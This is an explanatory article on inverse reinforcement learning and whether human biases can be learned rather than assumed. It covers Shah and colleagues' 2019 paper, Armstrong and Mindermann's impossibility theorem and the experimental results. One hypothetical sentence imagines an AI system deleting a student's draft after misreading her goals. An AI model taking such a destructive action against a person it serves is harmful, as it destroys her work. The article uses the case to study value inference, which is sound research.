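# Learning human biases instead of assuming them for reward inference

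## Why does inferring goals from behaviour need a model of human error?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what someone wants by watching what they do. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a goal, written as numerical rewards, and searches for behaviour that earns as much reward as possible, whereas IRL starts from the behaviour and searches for the rewards. IRL is attractive because people find it hard to write down everything they want from a machine, while records of people acting are plentiful. In the early and mid 2010s, AI alignment researchers expected to use IRL to make AI systems pursue what people intend. The naive version of the plan, as Lawrence Chan recalls in *Post-mortem'ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, was to collect a huge database of human behaviour, infer a reward function that represents human values, then train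 an AI to maximise it.

People make the same mistakes repeatedly, so anyone who infers goals from their behaviour needs some account of those mistakes. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) investigated whether a machine could learn this account from data, so that researchers would not have to write it by hand. Learning the mistakes worked better than assuming the wrong ones, but the neural network this required worsened the inference by more than the learning improved it.

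### A person on a grid

In the setting that Shah and colleagues used, a person walks on a grid of squares. The walker values a few squares, wants to avoid a few others, and is indifferent to the rest. At each step the walker moves north, south, east or west, or stays put. Sometimes a move fails, and the walker slips at right angles to the direction they chose.

The *world model* of this grid consists of the states (here, the walker's possible positions), the actions, the probabilities of where each action leads, and the number of steps available. The *reward function*, which is separate from the world model, assigns each situation a number for how much the person wants it. A *policy* specifies what the walker does in every square, or how likely each action is there. The *planner* is the procedure that turns a world model and a reward function into a policy. This can be written as π = D(w,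 r), where D is the planner, w the world model, r the reward function and π the policy. An observer doing IRL knows w, learns π by watching the walker (the *demonstrator*), and tries to recover r.

Suppose the walker passes a square three steps away and continues to one ten steps away. If the planner makes no errors, the far square must be worth more than the near one. If the planner tends to overlook nearby things, the same walk is much weaker evidence that the far square is worth more, because the walker may never have considered the near one. Any conclusion about r therefore depends on some assumption about D, which includes the person's biases.

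### Errors as random noise

The original IRL methods assumed a faultless planner. This is brittle, since a faultless planner working for the true reward would never produce even one wrong turn, so a single slip is enough to rule the true reward out. The usual repair is *Boltzmann rationality*, the assumption that people choose each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value:

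P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)), with the sum running over all available actions b.

Q(s, a) stands for the value of taking action a in state s and acting perfectly from then on. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

The first term is the immediate reward. The second takes the best value the person could achieve from each possible next state s′ and averages these values, weighted by the probabilities T. The factor γ shrinks rewards that come later.

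If two actions are worth 2 and 0, their exponentials are 7.39 and 1, so the person picks the better action with probability 7.39/8.39, or about 88%. Actions worth 12 and 10 would give the same probability, because only the difference in value matters. Many versions of the model multiply Q by a "rationality parameter" β. At β = 0 the person chooses uniformly at random, and as β grows they get closer to always choosing the best action.

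There is a decent case for this model. In an interview with Filan (2020), who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, Shah said that he had mostly come to accept it. He argued that a useful model of a person must give every action a reasonable probability and better actions a higher one, and the Boltzmann formula does both. The model is also still widely used. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes it as the standard model in reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers fit a reward function to people's choices between pairs of a language model's answers, usually with the same fixed β for every choice.

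The Boltzmann model is an odd picture of human limits, though. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that a perfectly Boltzmann person would need perfect estimates of what every action is worth. Such a person would make errors only when choosing between actions.

### How a repeated mistake turns into a wish

Under the Boltzmann model, errors are independent from one choice to the next, but human errors are often correlated. Suppose someone faces the choice above ten times and takes the worse action every time. If the actions are worth 2 and 0 to them, the formula gives that sequence a probability of about six in ten billion. If the values are swapped, so that the person prefers the action they keep taking, the probability rises to about 28%. The swapped reward makes the behaviour nearly 500 million times more likely, and each further repetition multiplies that ratio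 by about seven.

Shah made the same point to Filan using the example of a coin flip. Someone using a Boltzmann model could keep believing in the true reward only by assuming that the person flips a coin each time they are in that situation, and that the coin always lands on the bad action. It is far easier to conclude that the person likes the bad action.

Shah and colleagues illustrate this with a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects to need two weeks, and misses the deadline anyway. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own tasks will take. An observer who assumes human errors are only random noise can't tell whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. In the Future of Life Institute's *Inverse Reinforcement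 Learning and the State of AI Alignment with Rohin Shah* (2018), Shah guessed that an observer who assumed the student was optimal might infer that graduate students like to miss deadlines. Someone who knew about the planning fallacy would instead help the student meet the next deadline.

### The argument over modelling mistakes

Paul Christiano argued in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015) that predicting people extremely well, without asking which of their actions were mistakes, cannot deliver what people want from advanced AI. He imagined having unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a human would do after any sequence of observations. Even then, he thought it was a wide-open problem how to find any reasonable approximation to what that human wants.

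He argues that a perfectly accurate model of a person gets a machine as far as reproducing that person, mistakes included, "and no farther". To do better than the person, the machine needs to know which parts of the behaviour to keep and which to discard, and only a model of the mistakes provides that information. He therefore calls the error model "the main affair", not an afterthought. Ordinary machine learning can't find this model simply by rewarding better predictions, because better predictions don't separate the good part of a decision from the bad part.

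Random noise is a partial exception. If a person errs a little in every direction, a Boltzmann model can average the errors away, and a machine that optimises the inferred reward may well outperform the person. Christiano accepted that simple error models had been good enough in narrow domains, such as driving from one point to another. He doubted that they would work for designing a city or running a company, where human decisions are much more than rational choice with some noise.

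A direct response is to write particular biases into the planner. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) did this for false beliefs and temptation. Its simulated people walk around a small grid with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two doughnut shops. Bayesian inference starts with a range of possible people, each with their own preferences, beliefs, noise level and susceptibility to temptation, and gives more weight to those whose planning would produce the observed walks.

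In one test, the walker ends up at a doughnut shop on two outings out of three and at the café on the third. The method gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker prefers the café, because temptation can explain the doughnuts. Without temptation in the model, the inference favoured doughnuts and treated the café trip as noise. Of 50 people who judged the same three outings, 54% (plus or minus 7 points) thought the walker preferred the café, which is compatible with an even split. A separate experiment with 120 people gives better support. They had already seen signs that the walker favoured the café, and when the walker then went into the doughnut shop, they rated giving in to temptation as the most plausible explanation. These experiments used human judgement as the standard, so they show that the method reasons somewhat as people do, but not necessarily that it infers preferences correctly.

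Steinhardt and Evans, in *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), examined what happens when the model of the person is wrong. In their example, Alice has nine days to complete a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. They ran IRL on her choices day by day, once with a model that allowed only random noise and once with a model that also allowed her to overvalue the present. After six days of procrastination, the noise-only model implied with great confidence that Alice did not care about the task, a conclusion the model with present bias never led to.

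Predictive accuracy is a poor safeguard against inferring the wrong goal. Someone might spend 99 days on boring work to reach an important goal on day 100. A system that assumes the person enjoys boring work would predict their actions correctly 99% of the time. A system that infers the right goal but is slightly wrong about how the work leads to it could easily predict less accurately.

The second model interpreted Alice's behaviour correctly because it happened to contain the right bias. With the wrong bias, the inference would go wrong again. In Shah and colleagues' student example, an observer who attributes the late nights to overvaluing the present would naturally infer that the student enjoys writing through the night. An AI system acting on this inference might delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

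Random noise is too crude a model of human error, and a bias that a researcher picks by hand may be the wrong one for the person being modelled. The obvious next step was to learn the biases from data. Shah told Filan that his idea had been to "throw deep learning at the problem", inferring the planner and the reward together from behaviour. He knew this faced a serious obstacle, because Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann had proved that behaviour alone cannot separate the two.

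### Five biases to learn

Testing the idea requires knowing the demonstrators' true rewards and biases, which we cannot know for real people. Shah and colleagues therefore simulated five kinds of biased walker. They stress that these are examples and that real people may err in ways nobody has listed.

Two of the five come from *hyperbolic discounting*, a model of how people devalue the future. Many people prefer 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 dollars in 30 days, yet some of them take the 100 once the thirtieth day arrives. Suppose the present value of a sum is amount/(1 + 0.2 × days). Today, the 110 dollars are worth 110/7.2 = 15.3 and the 100 dollars are worth 100/7 = 14.3, so the person prefers to wait. On day 30, the 100 dollars are worth the full 100, but the 110 dollars are still a day away and worth only 110/1.2 = 91.7, so the preference reverses. Exponential discounting multiplies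 value by the same factor for every day of delay. It never causes this reversal, because the comparison depends only on the one day between the two sums.

On the grid this creates temptation. Suppose a prize worth 5 lies five steps away, and a prize worth 10 lies three steps beyond it. If the walker values each prize at prize/(1 + steps), it starts out rating the small prize at 0.83 and the large one at 1.11, so it sets off for the large one. One step short of the small prize, it rates the small one at 2.5 and the large one at 2.0, and wants to stop at the small one.

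A *naive* discounter assumes that their later self will rank the prizes as they do now, so they take the direct route, reach the small prize and stay there. A *sophisticated* discounter predicts that their preference will change and plans around it. If a ten-step detour avoids the small prize, the large one is still worth 0.91 from the start, compared with 0.83 for the small one, so the sophisticated walker takes the detour. In Shah and colleagues' example, the longer path is also more dangerous, so taking it would look like a pointless risk to an observer who assumes no bias.

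The next two biases concern probabilities. An overconfident walker overestimates the probability of each move's most likely result, and an underconfident walker underestimates it. Suppose a shortcut reaches a prize worth 10 with probability 0.8 and otherwise drops the walker on a square worth −10. Its expected value is 8 − 2 = 6, so a safe detour worth 7 is better. A walker who puts the chance of success at 0.95 values the shortcut at 9 and takes it. If the detour is worth only 5, the shortcut is better, but a walker who puts the chance of success at 0.7 values it at 4 and takes the detour. On the paper's grid, the overconfident walker takes the shortest path, along the edge of a large patch of bad squares, while the underconfident one makes a wide circuit to avoid bad squares they would probably never have hit.

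The last bias is *myopia*, which represents limited mental effort. The myopic walker plans only a few steps ahead, so it heads for a reward within that range even when a better one is further away.

All five biases are modelled as part of the planner, even the two that look like false beliefs about the world. Filan objected that much human bias consists of a wrong picture of the world, whereas this set-up assumes the world model is accurate. Shah replied that one can treat a wrong picture as part of planning, where the planner receives the true world model, distorts it, and plans with the distorted version. He agreed that this is not a natural description of how people go wrong.

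Shah and his co-authors first submitted the work to ICLR 2019, a machine-learning conference, under the title "Inferring Reward Functions from Demonstrators with Unknown Biases". The published version appeared under its present title in the proceedings of ICML, another machine-learning conference, held in Long Beach in June 2019.

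## If any reward fits any behaviour, how can biases be learned at all?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, gave the observer every advantage. Their observer knows the world model and knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so further watching adds nothing. Even this much knowledge puts no restriction on the reward function. Since the world model stays fixed, we can drop it and write D(r) for the policy that planner D produces from reward r. Their Theorem 1 then reads:

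For every policy π and every reward function r, there is a planner D such that D(r) = π.

The proof takes one line. Let D be the planner that ignores the reward and always outputs π.

A person who turns left at every junction may be a maximiser who values left at 1 and right at 0. She may also be a minimiser who values left at −1 and right at 0 and always picks the worst option, or an automaton who turns left regardless and wants nothing. Each of these candidate explanations of her policy is a *planner-reward pair*, and each predicts her behaviour perfectly. The automaton could even prefer to turn right, since its preferences don't affect its actions. A self-driving car that tried to serve her would turn left if she were the maximiser and right if she were the minimiser, but could turn either way if she were the automaton that wants nothing.

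IRL researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. Doubling every reward, or adding a constant to all of them, changes no preference, so it does no harm. Other ambiguities disappear once the observer has watched an optimal person in enough different environments. The ambiguity between rewards and biases remains, because for any environment there is an automaton that behaves just as the person does.

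A machine that treats the person's reward function as unknown can't guarantee low regret either. *Regret* is the gap between the most reward the machine could have earned and what it did earn. Using a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever the machine does, some reward function gives it at least half of the largest possible regret. Suppose the machine chooses once between turning left and turning right for the person, and rewards run from −1 to 1. The largest regret is 2, which the machine incurs by turning right for someone who values left at 1 and right at −1. Tossing a coin gives an expected regret of 1 for that person and for someone with the opposite values, and no other rule has a lower worst-case expected regret.

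Probabilities don't get round the problem. The probability of a policy given a reward is

P(π | r) = Σ P(π | r, D) P(D), with the sum running over all planners D.

The observer has to supply P(D), a prior belief about how people plan, before the formula can produce a result. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without another premise.

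### Simplicity does not rescue the inference

Results like Theorem 1 are known as no-free-lunch results, and they rarely cause problems in practice. Infinitely many curves pass through any set of points, but scientists can choose among them using Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. The main contribution of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper, published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2018, is an argument that Occam's razor doesn't rule out the automaton, even though the automaton seems contrived.

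They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it, its *Kolmogorov complexity*. Three "degenerate" pairs turn out to be nearly as simple as an explanation can be. They are general versions of the left-turner's three:

- The automaton combines a planner that always outputs π with a reward of zero everywhere.
- The maximiser combines a planner that takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward with a reward of 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else.
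- The minimiser has the same planner and reward with both signs reversed.

Suppose the simplest pair that fits the person takes a million bits to write as a program. Running that pair's planner on its reward produces π, and a few more lines of code turn π into any of the three degenerate pairs. If those lines take 200 bits, each degenerate pair needs at most 1,000,200 bits. The true explanation can therefore be at most 200 bits simpler than the degenerate pairs, and it may be far more complex.

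Negating both the planner D and the reward r in the true pair also gives a pair that fits. Let −D be the planner that treats any reward as D would treat its negative, so that −D(r) = D(−r). Then −D(−r) = D(r) = π, so the negated pair fits the behaviour exactly, and its description is only two minus signs longer. A machine that adopted this pair would work for the opposite of what the person wants.

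These proofs assume a "reasonable" programming language, meaning one that can express the extra lines briefly. Someone could design a language in which the true pair is the single symbol 0 and everything else is very long, but they would already need to know the true pair to do so.

Other measures of simplicity are little better. If the measure also penalises long running times, the automaton still counts as simple, because it takes no longer to run than the policy does. So do the maximiser and minimiser, provided that the planner can read the reward function's source code. Some people suggested requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex, which would exclude all three. But an observer could meet that requirement by treating the person as an automaton in half of all situations and as a maximiser in the rest.

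### Might the true explanation still be the simplest?

The proofs show that degenerate pairs are close to the minimum, but not that the "reasonable" pair, the one that matches human judgements about rationality, is any further from it. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that it is, and they give three arguments.

One argument is that a reasonable pair must contain a lot of detail about bias. In a well-known experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The planner must include anchoring and also specify how strong the effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Another argument is that judgements of rationality vary. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, people disagree about which answer to a standard decision puzzle is rational, and some change their minds when someone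 argues with them. An explanation that matches one person's judgements therefore contains information about that person as well as about the behaviour. Finally, thinkers have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to infer goals from behaviour.

A critic can accept every proof here and still think Occam's razor is enough. Each degenerate pair contains the policy, so it must include some way to generate it. If the shortest way is to run the person's real planner on their real reward, the true pair is the simplest and the degenerate pairs are slightly longer. None of the three arguments excludes this. The true pair can be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate equally complex behaviour.

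The critic can add that the same argument would make Occam's razor useless in physics, which few people believe. Any history of the universe fits an empty starting state plus a "law" that lists everything that happens. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* replies that it makes no practical difference which of two physical theories a physicist uses if they always make the same predictions, whereas two reward functions that predict the same behaviour can still lead a machine to do opposite things. I think this reply is mostly right, but physicists also ask what would have happened under other conditions, and a law that only lists events predicts the same events whatever the conditions.

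Armstrong and Mindermann's point about bias partly answers the critic. A reasonable pair implies how far the person falls short of their own goals in every situation. The degenerate pairs imply nothing so detailed, because the automaton and the maximiser never fall short and the minimiser falls short by the same amount at every step. A program for the reasonable pair must therefore encode both the behaviour and the size of the error in each situation. If no short procedure can compute those errors from the behaviour, the reasonable pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. Nobody has found such a procedure, but that is weak evidence that none exists, so the conjecture remains open.

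The sign flip is a harder problem for the critic. "Choose the lowest" is as short an instruction as "choose the highest", and a list of penalties is as short as a list of rewards. Even if no explanation is much simpler than the true pair, simplicity gives no good reason to prefer that pair to its opposite.

### Watching the same person on many tasks

Armstrong had made an early version of the argument in a blog post, *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*. He wrote that he had initially hoped complexity would separate the candidate explanations. Shah suggested in a comment that a bias, unlike a strange wish, shows up across many situations in which the person wants very different things. Someone who finishes papers, tax returns and kitchen repairs late might have a separate wish for lateness in each case, but one tendency to underestimate how long work takes explains all three. Shah's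 idea became the core of the 2019 paper.

Shah therefore proposed inferring one planner and many rewards, and preferring a planner that leads to simple rewards on new tasks. He thought only two of the post's five candidates would pass this test, the reasonable pair and its sign flip. To choose between them, he suggested assuming that people are closer to rational than to anti-rational on simple tasks.

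Shah and colleagues take nearly the same approach. They restate Theorem 1 with its proof and observe that the false explanations arise partly because a planner may do anything in each new environment. Their Assumption 1 is that the demonstrator "plans in the same way for sufficiently similar environments".

Taken literally, this assumption excludes nothing. Shah told Filan that he could not give it a formal meaning, because a long list of what to do in each environment technically counts as a single planner. The assumption must be combined with a preference for simple planners. In the code, this means using one neural network for every task, since neural networks tend towards simple solutions. Shah compared this to the problem of induction, where without some such preference nobody could dismiss the hypothesis that an unseen god will turn off the sun tomorrow.

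Given that preference, Assumption 1 counts against the automaton, which would have to memorise a separate policy for each of thousands of grids. This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, whose proof concerns Kolmogorov complexity. In a note introducing Armstrong's post, Shah wrote that the proof does not clearly extend to the simplicity penalties used in machine learning, although he thought it suggested they would fail too.

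Assumption 1 does not rule out the sign flip. If the demonstrator is optimal, "minimises the negative of the true reward" describes the same planner in every grid and predicts every move. Assumption 1 also does not rule out that the demonstrator never errs and has odd tastes. A walker who gives in to a small prize on the way to a large one may just like the small prize better. Shah's comment would have counted against such explanations if they needed complicated rewards, but the paper's method penalises complexity only in the planner.

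Shah and colleagues call this assumption strong, because people probably use different rules of thumb, and so have different biases, in different kinds of task.

### Two ways to exclude the opposite reward

To deal with the sign flip, Shah and colleagues add one of two further assumptions. Assumption 2a is that the demonstrator is "close" to optimal. This excludes the minimiser, which is as far from optimal as a planner can be, and gives another reason to reject the automaton. It doesn't rule out the flattering explanation, and if anything favours it, because a demonstrator with odd tastes and no biases is perfectly optimal. An observer who relies on Assumption 2a can therefore still mistake a bias for a preference whenever some reward would make the biased behaviour optimal.

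The algorithm defines "close" to optimal by starting the network as an optimal planner and then adjusting it to fit the behaviour. In principle, a network that minimises reward could have parameters close to those of one that maximises it. This was not a problem in the experiments, but Shah had no compelling explanation of why.

Assumption 2b, that the observer knows what the demonstrator wants in some of the tasks, is much more informative. If the observer knows that a walker wants the large prize and sees it stop at the small one, that rules out the flattering explanation. If the walker also generally heads towards things it wants, that rules out the minimiser and the automaton. The remaining planners agree on the known tasks but differ elsewhere, and for those the observer has to rely on Assumption 1.

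Known rewards are hard to obtain. Filan pointed out that the assumption is less realistic than it seems, because it requires knowing exactly what people want, not just roughly. Paying people in lottery tickets, a trick he mentioned from experimental economics, comes close to meeting this requirement, although it still assumes that people want to win. Two tickets give twice the chance of winning, so by the standard theory of rational choice they are worth exactly twice as much as one, whereas a second hundred dollars may be worth less to someone than the first.

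### Working within the theorem

Assumption 2a, about rationality, and Assumption 2b, about rewards, are what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*: beliefs about which rewards are likely, or about what counts as roughly rational behaviour, that observation cannot supply. Someone could watch the left-turner for a lifetime without learning that she is good at getting what she wants, or that she wants to go left at one particular junction. The observer has to assume one or the other. Shah and colleagues accept the theorem and try to add as few assumptions as possible. They claim only that their two methods do "not obviously fail" because of the theorem.

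Armstrong and Mindermann wrote that their theorem was no reason for despair, because there is a lot of room between the too-strong assumption that people are rational apart from noise and the too-weak assumption that explanations are simple. They cited the anonymous conference submission that became Shah and colleagues' paper as "a promising first try". They also noted that people judge one another's goals and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Since the theorem applies to humans too, people must already share normative assumptions.

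Inferring someone's reward would require assumptions even if we could look inside their head. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice holds a very strong poker hand against Bob, who is betting confidently, and she calls. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, based on his manner, that he has the better hand. These two rewards are exact opposites. Examining the algorithm in Alice's head could reveal which one she has, but only to someone who already knows which parts of it represent the cards, Bob and winning.

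### Does the impossibility matter in practice?

Shah began the project with the intuition that this theorem was like other no-free-lunch theorems in machine learning, which place few limits on what works in practice. The experiments partly changed his mind. With neither Assumption 2a nor 2b, the inferred rewards were worth almost nothing to the demonstrator, and he told Filan that the impossibility result "really does affect things". He still expected it to be a problem only in theory, but he no longer thought this method would be the way around it.

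Armstrong was less confident that suitable assumptions were within reach. When a commenter on his post argued that there were plenty of natural assumptions to choose from, he replied that nobody had defined them in nearly enough detail to make IRL work. The commenter gave the example of picking up a kitchen knife that morning and making a sandwich, when he could have stabbed himself. He argued that this one choice was enough to discard any theory on which he wanted the opposite of what he did.

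Armstrong agreed that rejecting any particular reward function is easy and takes at most one bit of information. But a vast number of wrong reward functions are simpler than the right one, and excluding them all would take so much information that the researcher would in effect be writing the right one by hand. He added that he did not want to abandon IRL, and that in his own research he was trying to spell out the missing assumptions.

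The two men had different goals. Armstrong wanted a machine to recover everything a person values, where a small error in the assumptions could be disastrous. On a grid with a few prizes, an observer who knows that the walker is roughly competent can already rule out most of the dangerous mistakes. The remaining question is how accurately a neural network can learn the rest.

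## How were the biases learned, and did that beat assuming them?

Shah and colleagues needed a model of the walker's planner that could represent many different biases and that they could adjust until it reproduced the walker's behaviour. They used a *differentiable planner*, a neural network that imitates planning and that gradient descent can train. Gradient descent repeatedly changes each number in the network slightly in the direction that reduces an error score.

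### A neural network that imitates planning

Their planner was a *value iteration network*, which Tamar, Wu and colleagues introduced in *Value Iteration Networks* (2016). It copies the structure of value iteration, a standard algorithm for finding the best policy when the rewards are known. The algorithm starts by giving every square a value of zero, then repeatedly applies the Bellman equation to every square, keeping the value of the best action each time.

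Suppose a prize worth 10 lies at the end of a corridor, moves never fail, and γ is 0.9. The first pass gives the prize's square a value of 10. The second pass gives the square next to it a value of 9, and the third gives the square after that 8.1. After enough passes, the walker can find the prize from anywhere in the corridor by moving to the neighbouring square with the highest value.

Tamar and colleagues noticed that one pass uses the same arithmetic as one stage of an image-recognition network. That stage slides a small window of weights across an image, multiplies the numbers under the window by the weights, and adds up the results. On a grid, the weights for "go north" are the discounted probabilities of where that move leads. If the move succeeds 80% of the time and slips to each side 10% of the time, a discount of 0.9 gives weights of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 for the square to the north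 and 0.09 each for those to the east and west. If those squares are worth 10, 0 and 5, going north is worth 7.2 + 0 + 0.45 = 7.65, plus any immediate reward. The network does this for every action and keeps the highest result for each square.

Training can change the weights, so they don't have to match the true probabilities. For an overconfident walker who thinks moves succeed 95% of the time, the weight for the square to the north would be 0.855 instead of 0.72. Shah told Filan that his networks probably could not compute the simulated biases exactly, but that they could get very close.

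Value spreads by only one step per pass, so the number of passes limits how far ahead the network can plan. In one set of experiments, Tamar and colleagues used 10 passes on 8×8 grids and 20 on 16×16 grids. Shah and colleagues used 10 passes on 14×14 grids, where opposite corners are at least 26 steps apart. Shah thought 10 passes were too few for exact value iteration.

Shah also told Filan that the network had learned badly at first, so he tried to work out by hand which weights would make it plan optimally. No weights could do this until he added a layer to the part of the network that processes the rewards. With that layer, the trained network improved a lot too. His hand-set weights led to the right moves but produced poor values, such as 3.3 for the right move and 3.25 for a wrong one. With only those two options, the Boltzmann formula would give the right move a probability of just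 51%. A network with these weights would predict a competent walker badly, so Shah trained the weights instead.

### Two ways to run the training

The network's error score is the *cross-entropy*. For a single choice, this is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the walker's action, so a probability of 0.9 scores 0.11 and a probability of 0.1 scores 2.30.

Gradient descent can reduce this error in two ways. If the rewards are known, it can train the planner by adjusting the network's weights while the rewards stay fixed. Once the planner is trained, it can freeze the weights and adjust the rewards until the network produces the walker's behaviour. A 14×14 grid has 196 rewards, one per square. Shah and colleagues compare the second method to studying an image classifier by keeping the classifier fixed and adjusting the image to find out what it responds to.

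Algorithm 1 assumes that the observer knows the rewards in some tasks (Assumption 2b). It first trains the planner on those tasks, so that the planner's weights encode the walker's biases. It then freezes the planner and infers the rewards in the remaining tasks.

Algorithm 2 relies on Assumption 2a, that the walker is close to optimal, and needs no known rewards. It has four steps:

1. Generate random grids and rewards, and compute what an optimal walker would do in them.
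2. Train the planner to imitate that optimal walker.
3. Freeze the planner and infer a first set of rewards from the real demonstrator's behaviour.
4. Starting from this planner and these rewards, adjust both together to fit the demonstrator's behaviour better.

The last step does not explicitly keep the planner close to optimal. Filan pointed out that the strength of the assumption therefore depends on incidental choices, such as how long the training runs and how large its steps are. He suggested penalising the network for moving away from the optimal weights. Shah agreed that this seemed better, and said he had used the starting point because it was the first approach he thought of and it seemed to work.

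### The test

Shah and colleagues simulated 12 demonstrators: an optimal walker and the five biased ones, each with and without Boltzmann noise. Each random grid had seven reachable squares with non-zero rewards, and walls covered at most half of the grid. The algorithms received 8,000 demonstrations, each a full policy for one grid. Algorithm 1 also received the true rewards for 7,000 of these and had to infer the rewards for the other 1,000. Algorithm 2 received all 8,000 without rewards and simulated another 7,000 optimal policies as a starting point. The researchers repeated everything with 10 random seeds and averaged the results.

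They scored each inferred reward function by planning perfectly for it and measuring what percentage of the maximum possible true reward the plan earned. This *percent reward* is forgiving in one respect. Shah told Filan that a good score mostly depended on identifying the most valuable square, although knowing about smaller prizes on the way also helped.

For comparison, the researchers tested the two usual assumptions, that the demonstrator is optimal and that it is Boltzmann rational. They trained the same kind of network on simulated optimal or Boltzmann walkers, froze it, and used it to infer rewards in place of an exact model. Every method therefore had the same kind of imperfect planner, and any difference in scores came from what the planner had learned. This fairly tests whether learning biases helps, but it does not show whether anyone should use the method. Someone willing to assume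 Boltzmann rationality would not need a neural network, and Shah said they would get better results without one.

### Where learning helped

The table shows average percent reward. Shah and colleagues report the averages over all 12 demonstrators, and the other two columns are averages of the individual results. The last row comes from a separate test in which they replaced the network with a nearly exact planner that assumes the demonstrator is optimal.

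| Method | All 12 | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume optimal | 67.0 | 86.6 | 47.4 |
| Assume Boltzmann | 79.7 | 74.6 | 84.8 |
| Algorithm 1 | 89.5 | 86.6 | 92.5 |
| Algorithm 2 | 86.4 | 87.0 | 85.8 |
| Exact value iteration | 71.9 | 95.8 | 48.1 |

Both algorithms beat both fixed assumptions on average, as Shah and colleagues predicted. But much of this advantage comes from handling noise rather than learning systematic biases. Assuming optimality works about as well as learning for demonstrators without noise, but fails badly for several noisy demonstrators. Assuming Boltzmann rationality does worse without noise.

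A harder test compares each algorithm with whichever fixed assumption did better for that demonstrator. The better assumption was always optimality for the six demonstrators without noise and Boltzmann rationality for the six with noise. The next table shows the difference in percentage points.

| Demonstrator | Algorithm 1, no noise | Algorithm 1, noise | Algorithm 2, no noise | Algorithm 2, noise |
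|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | −0.4 | +0.7 | +1.2 | +0.6 |
| Naive discounter | +4.7 | +21.2 | +1.1 | −1.5 |
| Sophisticated discounter | +4.3 | +24.3 | +0.4 | +2.5 |
| Myopic | −1.8 | +4.8 | −0.2 | +1.1 |
| Overconfident | −5.4 | −4.9 | −0.8 | +2.2 |
| Underconfident | −1.3 | −0.1 | +0.5 | +1.1 |

Algorithm 2 is never more than 2.5 points ahead. Its average of 86.4 is close to the 85.7 that an observer would get by always picking the better fixed assumption. The result is still useful because an observer may not know how noisy a person is, but it is weak evidence that the algorithm learned much about the five biases.

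Algorithm 1 learned something about hyperbolic discounting. For the noisy naive discounter, it earned 98.5% of the possible reward, compared with 77.3% for the Boltzmann assumption. This is likely because the noisy discounter errs more often when a prize is far away. It puts a low value on distant prizes, so its actions differ less in value, and a Boltzmann walker errs more when that happens. An observer who assumes ordinary discounting may take the extra errors as a sign that the prize isn't worth much. Algorithm 1 can learn the true pattern from the 7,000 grids where it is given the prizes' values.

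But across the other ten demonstrators, Algorithm 1's gains and losses almost cancel out. It did worse than the better fixed assumption for both overconfident walkers, although with noise the gap is only about as large as the two margins of error combined. Shah told Filan that he had expected known rewards to help much more. He and his co-authors suggest that Algorithm 2 benefits from starting with an optimal planner, a good first guess for most of these walkers, whereas Algorithm 1 has to learn planning from scratch.

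The scoring also doesn't capture everything the algorithms might have learned. Shah and colleagues suggest that assuming optimality works so well without noise because most of these walkers eventually reach the best square. An overconfident walker may take a reckless route there, but an observer who misreads the route can still identify the destination and score well. Myopic walkers are harder, and every method scored below 88% on them without noise. A myopic walker never compares two prizes that are far apart, so its behaviour probably gives little evidence of which is better.

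### Did the network cost more than learning gained?

Shah and colleagues conclude that the benefit of learning biases is "dwarfed" by the loss from using a neural network as the planner. They measured this loss by replacing the network with *soft value iteration*, which uses a smooth approximation to the maximum so that gradients can be computed through it. For action values of 2 and 0, for example, the approximation gives log(e² + e⁰) = 2.13 instead of 2. When the demonstrator was optimal, this planner recovered 98.1% of the possible reward, compared with 86.9% for Algorithm 1. Algorithm 2, which trains the planner and the rewards together, scored 88.5% in the paper's table of results. The paper's text gives 86.2% for Algorithm 2, but the table lists that figure for a variant that trains them in turn.

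An optimal demonstrator has no biases to learn, so it is the best case for a planner that assumes optimality. The conclusion does hold for the six demonstrators without noise, where the exact planner averaged 95.8%. Learning their biases gained almost nothing over assuming optimality, while using the network instead of the exact planner lowered the average by about nine points.

The result reversed when the demonstrators were noisy. The exact planner averaged 48.1%, compared with 92.5% for Algorithm 1 and 85.8% for Algorithm 2. For the noisy demonstrator with no other bias, the exact planner recovered only 8.7%. The network trained to assume optimality did about as badly, at 8.5%, so the problem is the assumption of optimality rather than the quality of the planning. Over all 12 demonstrators, both algorithms beat the exact planner by a wide margin.

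Shah and colleagues did not test an exact planner that assumes Boltzmann rationality, which would be the fairest comparison for noisy demonstrators. If exact planning added the same nine points to the Boltzmann assumption's 84.8%, it would reach about 94%, slightly ahead of Algorithm 1, but it would still be far behind on the two noisy discounters. This estimate is only a guess, but it suggests that "dwarfed" is too strong. The experiments show that a learned planner does worse than a good planner with roughly the right assumption, but better than a good planner with the wrong one.

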